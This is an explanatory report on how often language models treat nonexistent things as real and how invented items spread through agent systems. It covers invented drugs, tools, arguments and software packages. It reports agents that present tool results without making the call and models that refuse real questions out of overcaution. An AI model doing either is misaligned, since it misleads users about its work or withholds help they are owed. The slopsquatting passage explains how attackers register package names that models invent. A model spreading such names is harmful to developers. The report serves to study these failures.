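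The wording of the invented terms probably contributes too. "Entermolecule chemistry" sounds as if it involves molecules in the gut, so a model can build a definition from the parts of the name, but nothing in the name suggests a year. The broad definition of abstention may also lower the figures for dates, since an answer that no date is on record can count as abstention.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

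Larger models are not always less likely to treat a nonexistent thing as real. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the rate on questions about the meaning of invented terms fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. On questions about the location of invented events and other entities, the largest model had a higher rate (43.1%) than the smallest (33.3%). Llama's rate on the meaning of terms rose from 26.4% at 8 billion parameters to 50.9% at 70 billion, but the larger model is also a later version, so size may not be the only cause.

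Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did well when asked directly whether something existed but badly otherwise. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on its low reasoning setting, accepted 4.1% of invented terms when asked if they existed but gave a place of origin for 72.7%. Jung and Gonen did not test the same model before and after reasoning training, so their results alone can't show that the training caused this pattern.

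*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Fine-tuning models to reason made their abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields that such training concentrates on. Making models larger helped little. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often have an internal signal that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't reflect it. Earlier studies similarly found models that had an internal signal of unfamiliarity but answered anyway.

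More reasoning is not necessarily worse than a little. With GPT-OSS 20B on its medium setting, the rate for places fell from 72.7% to 43.9%. This drop may not reflect a real improvement, because the model ran out of room before finishing three quarters of these answers, and Jung and Gonen calculate the rate from the finished ones. The questions it finished answering may have been unusual in some way. On the high setting, it finished so few answers that they reported no rates.

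Training on specialist text has mixed effects too. Averaged over the four basic questions, Google's medical model MedGemma 4B accepted 47.2% of invented medical terms, against 90.1% for the general model it came from. BioMistral, another medical model, did worse than its general counterpart (76.0% against 66.8%), and so did the legal model SaulLM (89.7% against 63.8% on legal terms). Perhaps training on a lot of legal text makes a phrase like "contempt bonis" more familiar to a model without teaching it which phrases lawyers actually use, but nobody has tested this. A hospital or law firm should not assume that a specialist model is safer.

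### Rare things and overcautious models

People are much more likely to ask a hospital's model about rare diseases than about an invented concept such as entermolecule chemistry. Jung and Gonen therefore compared invented concepts with rare ones, which appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. They calculated how often the model abstained for each of the 64 combinations of eight models, four questions and two types of concept. Abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those on rare concepts and 0.306 with those on common ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

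This makes invented diseases a useful stand-in for rare ones when testing a model, because experts don't need to check the answers. The correlation shows that the two rates rise and fall together, but they may not be equal.

If models treat rare and invented things alike, they are probably reacting to unfamiliarity, which is a poor guide to whether something exists. A model that correctly refuses to discuss Clutterine may refuse to discuss a real but obscure drug for the same reason. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most reliably on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so their good scores may come partly from declining more often in general.

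How much this matters depends on how often people ask about real and nonexistent things. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's model gets 10,000 questions a month about drugs, and ten of them concern a drug that does not exist because someone misspelt or misheard a name. A model that accepts 40% of nonexistent drugs gives four false answers. A more cautious version accepts 10% and gives one, but it also declines 8% of questions about real drugs, where the first declined 5%. It therefore prevents three false answers but refuses about 300 more questions about real drugs. That might still be a good trade if a false answer could poison someone, but a bad one if doctors grow tired of refusals and stop using the system.

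### Tests with other materials

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sets a very similar task. One part splices together names of animals, plants, medicines and the like, checks the results against a fixed reference source, and asks the model for more information about them, as with the animal "Penapis lusitanica". In another part, the model has to explain businesses, events and products invented by other language models. The false acceptance rate is the share of nonexistent things that a model describes anyway. It has the same form as the hallucination rate in PhantomBench, but the standards for nonexistence differ, since a spliced name in *HalluLens* only has to be missing from a reference source such as a list of species, while a name in PhantomBench has to be missing from billions of web pages.

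AbstentionBench is much broader. It includes questions with false premises, but also questions that are outdated, vague, subjective or have no known answer. A model that asks for missing details can still fail to notice that a question about the current king of France assumes a king who doesn't exist. The 24% decline after reasoning training covers all these types of question together, so it is only indirect evidence about how models treat nonexistent things.

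The company Artificial Analysis measures something less directly related to this question, but updates its measurements often. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asks difficult factual questions that have real answers, in business, law, health, software and other fields. It counts a wrong year for a real merger as a hallucination, even though the model has not named anything nonexistent. The test measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks a fact. A model that guesses readily may also be more likely to describe an invented drug, but this is speculation.

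They subtract the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so that abstaining costs nothing. In the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, a wrong answer costs the same one point when the stated confidence threshold is 50%. They also report a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one.

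### The newest models

Guessing on hard factual questions now lowers the leading models' scores much less than it did. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three leading models scored above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, from the time of GPT-5.5, with 33, and GPT-6 Astra led a subsequent one with 44. In October 2026 the company removed the easiest questions, which lowered most models' scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67.

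Much of this gain comes from more correct answers. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so its net score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong. It answers the remaining 9% only partly or not at all. It therefore gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it fails to get right. (Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%.) Its predecessor, Fable 5, was similar. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on Fable 5's release, the model led on accuracy and net score but came only 15th at avoiding hallucination.

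Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate on the current test, at 4%. Neither is among the top three for net score, the lowest of which is 64. These figures imply that Carbon gets at most about 66% of the questions right and at most about 4% wrong. It leaves unanswered many questions that Fable 5.2 gets right, but makes far fewer errors. If the test deducted three points per error instead of one, Carbon would have a higher net score than Fable 5.2 as long as it got more than about half the questions right.

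A low rate alone doesn't prove much, because a model with little knowledge can get one by declining nearly everything. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is next on the list after the two Geminis, with 8%. On Artificial Analysis' earlier leaderboard, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of all, 1%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is not among the three leaders on any of these measures. OpenAI also published little about hallucinations in the previous version. The technical report released with that model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has a single subsection on hallucinations, which covers conversations that users had flagged. People flag conversations that went wrong, so these results don't give a rate for ordinary use. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the card gives "barely any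 details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), a sibling of the Fable models, reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no access to outside sources. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Newer versions evidently don't always improve on this. Anthropic also tests whether its models resist false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier card, describes Claude Mythos Preview as the best Claude model up to then on nearly every measure of honesty.

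There appears to be no public figure for how often the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, accept an invented name, and Jung and Gonen tested none of them. The closest figure is the 41.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The gains on factual questions may not carry over, because learning about more real drugs reduces a model's errors about those drugs, but there are no facts to learn about Clutterine, which doesn't exist.

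### One set of answers, several rates

Hallucination rates from different studies are rarely comparable, mostly because the studies use different denominators. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the August version of GPT-5 an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49% on SimpleQA. The two add up to 95%, so OpenAI seems to divide errors by all questions, with the model declining the remaining 5%. Artificial Analysis would divide errors by only the questions the model did not get right, so the same results would give a rate of 91% (49/54).

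| Out of 100 questions | GPT-5 on SimpleQA | Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 79 |
| Wrong | 49 | 12 |
| Partial or no answer | 5 | 9 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 49% | 12% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 52% | 13% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not right | 91% | 57% |

Comparing hallucination rates can be misleading because some are a share of all questions and others are a share of only the questions the model didn't get right. Jackson and colleagues reported a rate of 81% for GPT-5 on their own questions, while OpenAI reported 49% on a different test. But GPT-5 got 39% of Jackson and colleagues' questions right, and the 81% covers only the other 61%, so it was wrong on 49% of all their questions. That matches OpenAI's figure, though the testers may have used different settings.

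Each of these rates is useful for a different purpose. People deciding whether to rely on a model's answers need to know what share of them are wrong, which for Fable 5.2 is about 13%. A study of whether models admit ignorance should leave out questions the models answered correctly. A headline that gives a rate without its denominator can mislead readers.

Even with a fixed definition, the rate can change depending on how results are averaged and whether unfinished answers are counted. Jung and Gonen report that Llama 3.1 8B accepted 13.8% of invented things when asked what they meant. That average weights each of the 17 categories equally, so the 28,347 terms from the largest medical source count no more than the 300 natural disasters. If every invented thing counts equally instead, the rate in their data is 18.8%, because the model did worse than average on those medical terms. Unfinished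 answers make a bigger difference, since the 43.9% described above for GPT-OSS 20B on its medium setting would be 10.8% if the denominator included the answers it never completed.

Refusals create another difficulty because models refuse for different reasons. Fable 5 declines some science questions under Anthropic's safety policies, and testers can use a fallback, meaning another model answers those questions instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when the testing company Vals AI counted the refusals as failures. Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5.2 results as including a fallback, so a different model may have produced some of the answers. Without a fallback, a safety refusal would presumably count as "not attempted" and lower the hallucination rate, just as an honest "I don't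 know" does.

The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of model, as the jump from 6.3% to 41.6% shows. Access to search also matters. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which search before answering, often abstain where a model without search would not. Studies also disagree on how to establish that something does not exist. A plant species that a botanist named last month is real, but a test that relies on documents from 2023 or an old list of species would count it as nonexistent.

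### From an answer to a decision

All of these tests give the model a question to answer. PhantomBench and the similar task in HalluLens supply the invented name, so they measure how often a model accepts it as real. They reveal little about how often a model introduces a nonexistent thing on its own during another task, for example by adding an invented package to a program. Measuring that requires different tests that use packages or patients' records as the unit.

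They also give every error the same weight. A made-up history for the "Octave of Florian", an invented holiday, counts as much as a made-up dose of Clutterine. Nearly all these answers went only to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recorded whether each one abstained. In a hospital, the pharmacist might have searched for Clutterine and found nothing, or the ordering program might have sent the closest match. We can't tell from a hallucination rate of 41.6% which would happen.

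## How does an invented item travel through a system to a wrong decision?

To cause a wrong decision, an invented item has to get past whatever checks the system has, and the decision has to depend on it. A simple formula combines these two conditions with the hallucination rate:

expected wrong decisions = tasks × rate of invented items × share not caught × share on which the decision depends

Suppose a hospital's summariser processes 10,000 patient files and puts one invented item in 3% of the summaries. Pharmacists and software miss 20% of these items, and an order depends on half of the ones they miss:

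10,000 × 0.03 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 30

The summariser invents 300 items, of which 60 get past the check and 30 lead to a wrong order. Halving the share of items that are invented, the share of those that get past the check, or the share of those that lead to a wrong order would halve the number of wrong orders, so a better check can help as much as a better model.

Each share has to be measured on the items left after the previous step. The last share is therefore the share of *missed* items that matter, which may differ from the share of all invented items that matter. If half of the 300 items could affect an order, and pharmacists catch 90% of the harmless ones but only 70% of the others, they still miss 60 items. But 45 of those matter, so there are 45 wrong orders, rather than the 30 that a share of one half would give. The estimate could also be too high, if people check the important items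 more carefully.

The result is also an average. If most of the inventions have one cause, such as a faulty template, the hospital might have no wrong orders for months and then hundreds in a week.

### Fifty chances to invent something

An agent can invent something at every step of a task. If the chance is 1% per step, the chance of at least one invention in 50 steps is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

At 0.1% per step, it is only 4.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same arithmetic around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to s is about:

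H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s, the success rate for the whole task, at 50%, a model that is right 99% of the time on each step can manage 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can manage 693. Small improvements in per-step accuracy therefore let a model complete much longer tasks.

Both formulas assume that the error rate is constant and that errors at different steps are independent. Treating every run with an error as a failure also assumes that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiments contradict the assumption of a constant error rate.

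Shared errors break the independence assumption. At 1% per step, a 50-step run contains 0.5 inventions on average, however they are distributed. But if inventions come in groups of five, such as one made-up name and four later steps that repeat it, only about one run in ten contains any. The 39.5% figure, which assumes independence, would then greatly overstate how many runs go wrong and understate how badly the affected runs go wrong.

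A second reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same invented items as the first. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of invented items would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were unrelated. But if both are language models trained on similar text, their mistakes are probably related. The models that matched medical phrases to codes, for instance, invented codes for mostly the same phrases. In the worst case, the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed, and together they still miss 20%.

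### One run from plan to answer

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent had to identify the academic publisher of a certain paper. They record each step of a run as a thought, an action (usually a call to a tool, such as a search engine) and an observation (what the tool returns).

Before searching for anything, the agent guessed in its plan that the publisher was Elsevier. The guess then influenced its searches. The web results did not confirm Elsevier, and a search for a *Journal of Mathematical Semantics* turned up no publisher. At step 4, the agent still answered "Elsevier", which was wrong.

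This run produced no error messages. The searches worked, and the agent carried on as if a lack of evidence against its guess were enough. Checking whether the publisher existed would not have helped, because Elsevier is a real company, but a made-up publisher could have got from the plan to the answer in the same way.

When the researchers prompted the model Qwen3-32B to find the source of the error, it picked step 4, where the agent stated the wrong answer, but the human annotators picked step 1. A developer who followed the model's diagnosis would add a check at the end and leave the planning unchanged.

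### Finding the step responsible

Liu and colleagues define the responsible step by asking what would have happened otherwise. Take a run τ that ended in the wrong answer. Correct step t, let the agent continue from there, and call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The responsible step t* is the earliest one whose correction leads to the right answer:

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }

Here y is the answer a run gives and y* is the true answer. In practice, ten annotators read the runs and judged which step this was, helped by suggested diagnoses from language models. They initially agreed on the step 77.9% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Rerunning an agent would not always identify the step either, because the new run might go wrong for a different reason or succeed by luck.

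The collection has 693 runs, averaging 7.6 steps, from seven agent frameworks. In 443 of them the final answer was wrong. The researchers sorted these into five categories and tested whether 13 models could find the responsible step. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best:

| Category | Typical error | Runs | Steps found by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Writing a nonexistent or misleading fact into the plan | 67 | 25.4% |
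| Retrieval | Misreporting what a document contains | 82 | 45.1% |
| Reasoning | Drawing a wrong conclusion or miscalculating | 118 | 64.4% |
| Human interaction | Accepting a false statement from the user | 73 | 50.7% |
| Tool use | Leaving out a necessary call or giving a tool the wrong input | 103 | 14.6% |
| All | | 443 | 41.1% |

Guessing at random would have found 8.7%. GPT-5 reached 42.7%, slightly above the overall figure, when it read the runs one step at a time instead of all at once, but this took more than three times as many tokens. When it read whole runs, its accuracy fell from 40.3% for runs of up to five steps to 23.9% for those of 11 or more.

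These figures probably make the problem look harder than it usually is. The researchers removed runs that had visibly failed and every run on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all agreed about whether and where it had gone wrong, so the remaining runs were difficult by design. For the same reason, the 443 wrong answers out of 693 are not a hallucination rate. Most of the runs came from agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the models that searched for the errors date from 2025 or earlier. Current agents may make different errors, and current models may be better at finding them.

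The tool-use result is still worrying because readers often cannot see tool-use errors in the text. A reader can recognise a wrong calculation from the calculation alone, but has to keep track of the state of the outside system at the time to recognise that an agent called a tool unnecessarily.

### Models that build on their own errors

The Elsevier run suggests that an early invention makes later errors more likely. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) tested this idea on early chatbots. In one test, the researchers listed 12 one-way flights between cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one particular city to another. The correct answer was always no. GPT-4 often answered yes and then described a route, which in one case included a flight from City K to City G that was not on the list. When the researchers asked about that flight in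 a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that it did not exist.

Across this and two other tests, on prime numbers and US senators, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims when shown them separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. A lack of knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain these claims. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working anything out, and then wrote an explanation to match. Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing. Asking the models to think step by step first made wrong answers much rarer, but when GPT-4 still went wrong, it usually built on an earlier mistake.

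These models are long out of date, but later experiments have found similar effects. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors this history contained, the less accurate even very large models were on the hundredth addition.

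The Qwen3 models did not have this problem when their reasoning mode was on: their accuracy stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. For models without reasoning, removing the old answers from the history also helped. A model is therefore less likely to build on an error if the error is no longer in its context or if it works out the next step afresh.

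Errors are harder to treat as independent when a model writes a long text, because each sentence is supposed to follow from the last. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, split long answers into separate claims and checked whether each had support. In the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the one before it was unsupported. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. This is direct evidence that the errors are not independent, though some of the effect may arise because some parts of an answer are harder than others.

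Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the same data support a more favourable reading, because the 8-billion-parameter model made fewer errors than the smallest model, though they were more clustered. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. After an unsupported claim, the larger model's chance was 1.71 times as high, or about 50%. The larger model was therefore more accurate just after a mistake than the smallest model was after a supported claim.

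The later errors in a cluster were also harder to detect. The model's uncertainty rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then fell almost immediately. Semantic entropy, a common detection method, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. It was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another than on the claim that began the cluster. Detectors that rely on uncertainty are therefore more likely to catch an invention when it first appears than when the model elaborates on it.

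### Models that revise each other

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report an apparently opposite result. They had one model answer a question and a second model update the answer. In half the runs, a third model then updated it again. Each model saw the question and all the earlier answers. The questions covered ten topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire.

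The researchers split each answer into claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based on a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement. In the 250 chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

They also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The later model corrected 35.2% of them, made 19.4% less wrong, left 21.3% as false as before, made 7.3% worse, and deleted 11.4%. In 3.8% of cases, it spoiled or removed a true claim. So some of the improvement in the score came from saying less. An answer with fewer specific details has less room for invention, but it may also have lost a detail that someone needed.

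The order of the models makes the result harder to interpret. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score exactly equals the average for first answers, and Llama 3 70B's exactly equals the average for third answers. Evidently GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went last, so the score might have fallen simply because Llama writes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3.

A further test in the same paper, with the models in different orders, suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two, which is clearly better than the 0.418 it averaged when it went first. If the two sets of runs are comparable, reading the earlier answers accounts for roughly half of the fall from 0.422 to 0.272, and the choice of the last model accounts for the rest.

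Jamshidi and colleagues describe an experiment in which they insert false claims into an early answer and trace them through the chain, which would show more directly what happens to an invention. They also describe chains of five and seven models. But they publish no results for either, so their averages do not show how long a particular invention would survive.

The findings on snowballing and on revision can both be right. In the snowballing tests, a model continued its own text after giving an answer, whereas in the chains, a different model rewrote a finished text about a well-known subject. A model trained on texts about photosynthesis can recognise a false claim about it. But a model can't learn from its training which medicines a particular patient takes, so if the first model writes "Clutterine", the second has little basis for rejecting it unless it can see the original file.

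### When a later step corrects an error

Two other studies did plant errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, process a long series of records and number each one. The model never miscounted on its own. After about a hundred records, Serval raised the number in one of the model's earlier lines by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the false number and was still ten too high 16 to 20 records later.

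In another 20 runs, a program gave the model a short reminder of the correct number before each new record. The model returned to the right count every time, usually at the next record. In this task, the error persisted only when the model had no reliable source outside its own history. However, the task is artificially simple, and the program already knew the answer, whereas a real system would need some way to obtain it.

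Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, used more realistic tasks, with simulated calendars, weather services, patient records and shops. In each test run, software intercepted the agent's first tool call and swapped one value for a wrong one in the correct format. For example, it changed London to Manchester, or replaced a calendar event's number with one that matched no event. The agent received the result of the altered call and carried on. Gurram compared each test run with a normal run of the same task by the same model.

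Over 1,085 pairs, the share of runs that failed rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran without an error message, the rise was 44.7 percentage points. The rise was larger in these cases because an error message gives an agent a reason to try again, whereas a weather report for Manchester looks normal. The overall rise was also smaller because one of the seven models rarely called any tools and another mostly made calls that were invalid anyway, so the swap hardly affected either.

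The 22-point rise roughly measures the product of the last two shares in the formula, since it counts planted errors that the agent failed to correct and that changed the outcome. In the hospital example, that product was only 10%. But the experiment had no human reviewer, its models are now old, and more than half of the runs failed even without a planted error. The scoring was also strict, since a run usually counted as a failure unless the agent repeated the call with the right value. An agent that noticed the problem and gave up would have failed too.

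Most of the planted errors were invisible to anyone who saw only the final answer. Gurram had three language models judge the same pairs by comparing each answer with a short description of the task. The planted errors raised the failure rate they reported by just 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. A description such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" does not give the actual temperature, so a judge cannot use it to spot a wrong one.

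A later step is most likely to correct an invented item if it can check the item against something not derived from it, such as the original document, a database or solid knowledge of the subject. An error message also helps. A step that receives only the previous step's output, and is supposed to continue from it, will probably keep the invented item.

### Tools and inputs that do not exist

The invented item can also be part of the system itself, such as a tool. A developer gives an agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs the agent must fill in. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "tool hallucination" for cases in which a model makes up a tool or uses a real one that is irrelevant to the task.

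They wrote questions that a model could answer only with a particular tool, for 296 different tools, and then took the tool away. In one version of the test, the model had no tools at all. Asked for the current time in Park Forest Village, it might invent a tool called `get_current_time` and make up the time as well. In the other version, the model had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the question was about the weather. The right response in both was to say that the task was impossible. Another language model judged the answers:

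| Model | Training or mode | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trained to use tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trained to reason before using tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The two trained versions of Qwen2.5 learned from the same data with the same rewards, but only one had to write out its reasoning first, so the reasoning itself probably caused most of the increase. Training a model on school mathematics, without any tools, also raised the rates. The trained models improved at the tasks they were trained on, so a developer who looked only at the usual scores would see an improvement.

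This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning stops models from building on their earlier errors, but the running-total task always had a correct next step, which reasoning helped the models find. In the tool tests, the correct response was to stop. All the models in the table are fairly small. The newer Qwen3 rarely invented a tool when it had none, even with reasoning on, but its error rates were much higher when it had an irrelevant tool.

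An agent can also invent the result of a real tool. Gurram found that agents reported results without having made any call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened largely because of the software around the model. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, the program took the answer and never ran the call, so the "observation" in the answer was only a prediction. People found this hard to spot. Three annotators labelled a sample of the runs after seeing the same short task descriptions as the judges, and in eight runs with no tool calls, most of them accepted the answer as correct.

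Newer models make fewer errors with tools, but they make more when a tool is renamed. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) always provided a tool that could do the job, yet four recent strong models chose a wrong or nonexistent tool for 3.9% to 8.6% of requests. When the researchers replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name, the rates rose to between 19.6% and 31.4%.

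To find out why, they removed the list of tools and asked six models ten times which tool they would call. On average, a model gave its most frequent answer in 61% to 78% of its attempts. Models seem to learn what a weather tool is usually called, much as they learn how drug names usually end. If the real tool has another name, a model can still use the learned name even though the correct one is in the list it was given. If a routine software update renames a tool, a model could therefore keep calling the old name, which no longer works.

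A call to an invented tool usually fails visibly, but an invented argument can be harder to notice. An agent that needs a customer's number and does not have it may make one up in the right format, and that number may belong to another customer. The call then succeeds, and the refund goes to the wrong person. Qi and colleagues tested two small models with renamed arguments. In about a quarter of the calls where the models chose the right tool, they made up an argument name or gave an invalid or incorrect value.

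### Memory and shared files

When a task ends, an agent normally loses everything it has written, including anything it invented. To prevent this, many developers give the agent a memory, a file or database where it can save notes, and software adds the relevant notes to the model's input when a later task begins. Agents that work together may also read and write the same files. In both cases, an invented item can persist after the run that produced it ends.

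Saving a note can also remove signs that it was unreliable. Suppose a model working from a muffled recording writes "possibly Clutterine, unclear" in its working notes but saves "takes Clutterine" in its summary. A model that opens the summary a month later won't see the original doubt or the recording.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, 6 of the 60 invented items that nobody caught end up in shared files, and that 50 later tasks read each of them. Another 300 tasks then begin with an invented item in their input, equal to the number of invented items the summariser originally produced. If reviewers miss 20% of these and half of the missed ones matter, there are 30 more wrong orders. The number could well be higher, because reviewers may trust an item in a saved record more than one in a fresh summary.

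None of the experiments described here followed an invented item from one task to another. Serval's false count comes closest, since the model took a number from its own history as fact in every run, but only within a single task. Models would probably treat saved notes similarly, though how often would depend on what an agent saves and whether it rechecks the original source. A reasoning model that ignores its earlier answers within a conversation might still rely on a memory file because it is instructed to.

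Shared files can also make an invention look well supported. If three agents read the same page and all report that the patient takes Clutterine, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the page alone. A vote among them would confirm the error, and they might outvote a fourth agent that had seen only the original file.

The same thing can happen wherever agents leave something for others. A coding agent may add an invented package to a project's list of required software, or a robot may mark a nonexistent object on a map that other robots use. Deleting the item where it first appeared does not delete the copies. Finding that place is hard even when one log covers the whole run, and with a shared memory the responsible step may be in a different agent's log, from a different task months earlier.

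## What happens when coding systems install software that was invented?

Researchers have traced invented names further in software than in most other fields. In one case, they traced a name from a model's answer to malware that somebody later uploaded under that name. They can do this because package registries show definitively whether a name exists and usually record when someone created the package.

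### From a failed command to a working one

A package is a bundle of ready-made code, and an install command requests it by its exact name from the registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). If no package has that name, the command fails with an error. The developer or agent loses some time, but nothing harmful reaches the computer.

Once someone registers the invented name, the model's answer is the same, but the command that used to fail now installs whatever the new owner uploaded. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Reading the code after installing the package may be too late, because installation can already run it. According to Koi Security, npm automatically runs certain scripts during installation, including those in the package's dependencies.

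Security researchers call registering these invented package names slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) cites a report that credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The word is a play on typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package's name.

Sometimes the name a model invents already belongs to a harmless, unrelated package. In September 2026, Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of inventions, and all four existed on PyPI (*Slopsquatting*, 2026). One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest to someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files. The package for that job is `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012. A check that the package exists would approve `tabula`, and the developer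 would get a harmless package that doesn't extract tables from PDFs. The same check would also approve a malicious package that an attacker had already uploaded.

### The 2024 baseline

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) published the first large study of invented packages. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

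Spracklen and colleagues took package names from install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output, and also asked each model twice per sample which packages were needed. They did not rely on import statements because an import statement gives the name of a module, which can differ from the name of the package that contains it. For example, Python code that imports `yaml` normally needs a package called PyYAML. The researchers then looked for every name they had collected in lists of all PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

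Of 2.23 million package names that models generated, 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

The overall figure still appeared in an August 2026 headline, *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026). But 13 of the 16 models were open ones, all released by early 2024, so the average mostly reflects models that few people would now choose for programming.

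The findings on repetition may matter more today, because an attacker gains little from a name that a model produces once by chance. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and did not come back at all in 39%. However, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model, so most would reach only that model's users.

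The models often had some information that the names were wrong. When the researchers asked four of them whether a package was valid, three correctly classified names from their own output more than 75% of the time. As with Jung and Gonen's invented terms, asking directly whether something existed produced better answers than giving a task that assumed it did.

### Five newer models

Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They produced 199,840 answers in April 2026. In November, version 4 of the study replaced all the earlier results:

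| Model | Invented, as a share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented package | Declined or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The first rate is per package mention and the second is per answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned a package about 30,200 times in 39,969 answers, and 1,098 of those mentions (3.63%) were of invented packages. These mentions appeared in roughly 935 answers, or 2.34% of the total. The rate per answer is lower because many answers mention no package, and an answer with three invented packages counts only once.

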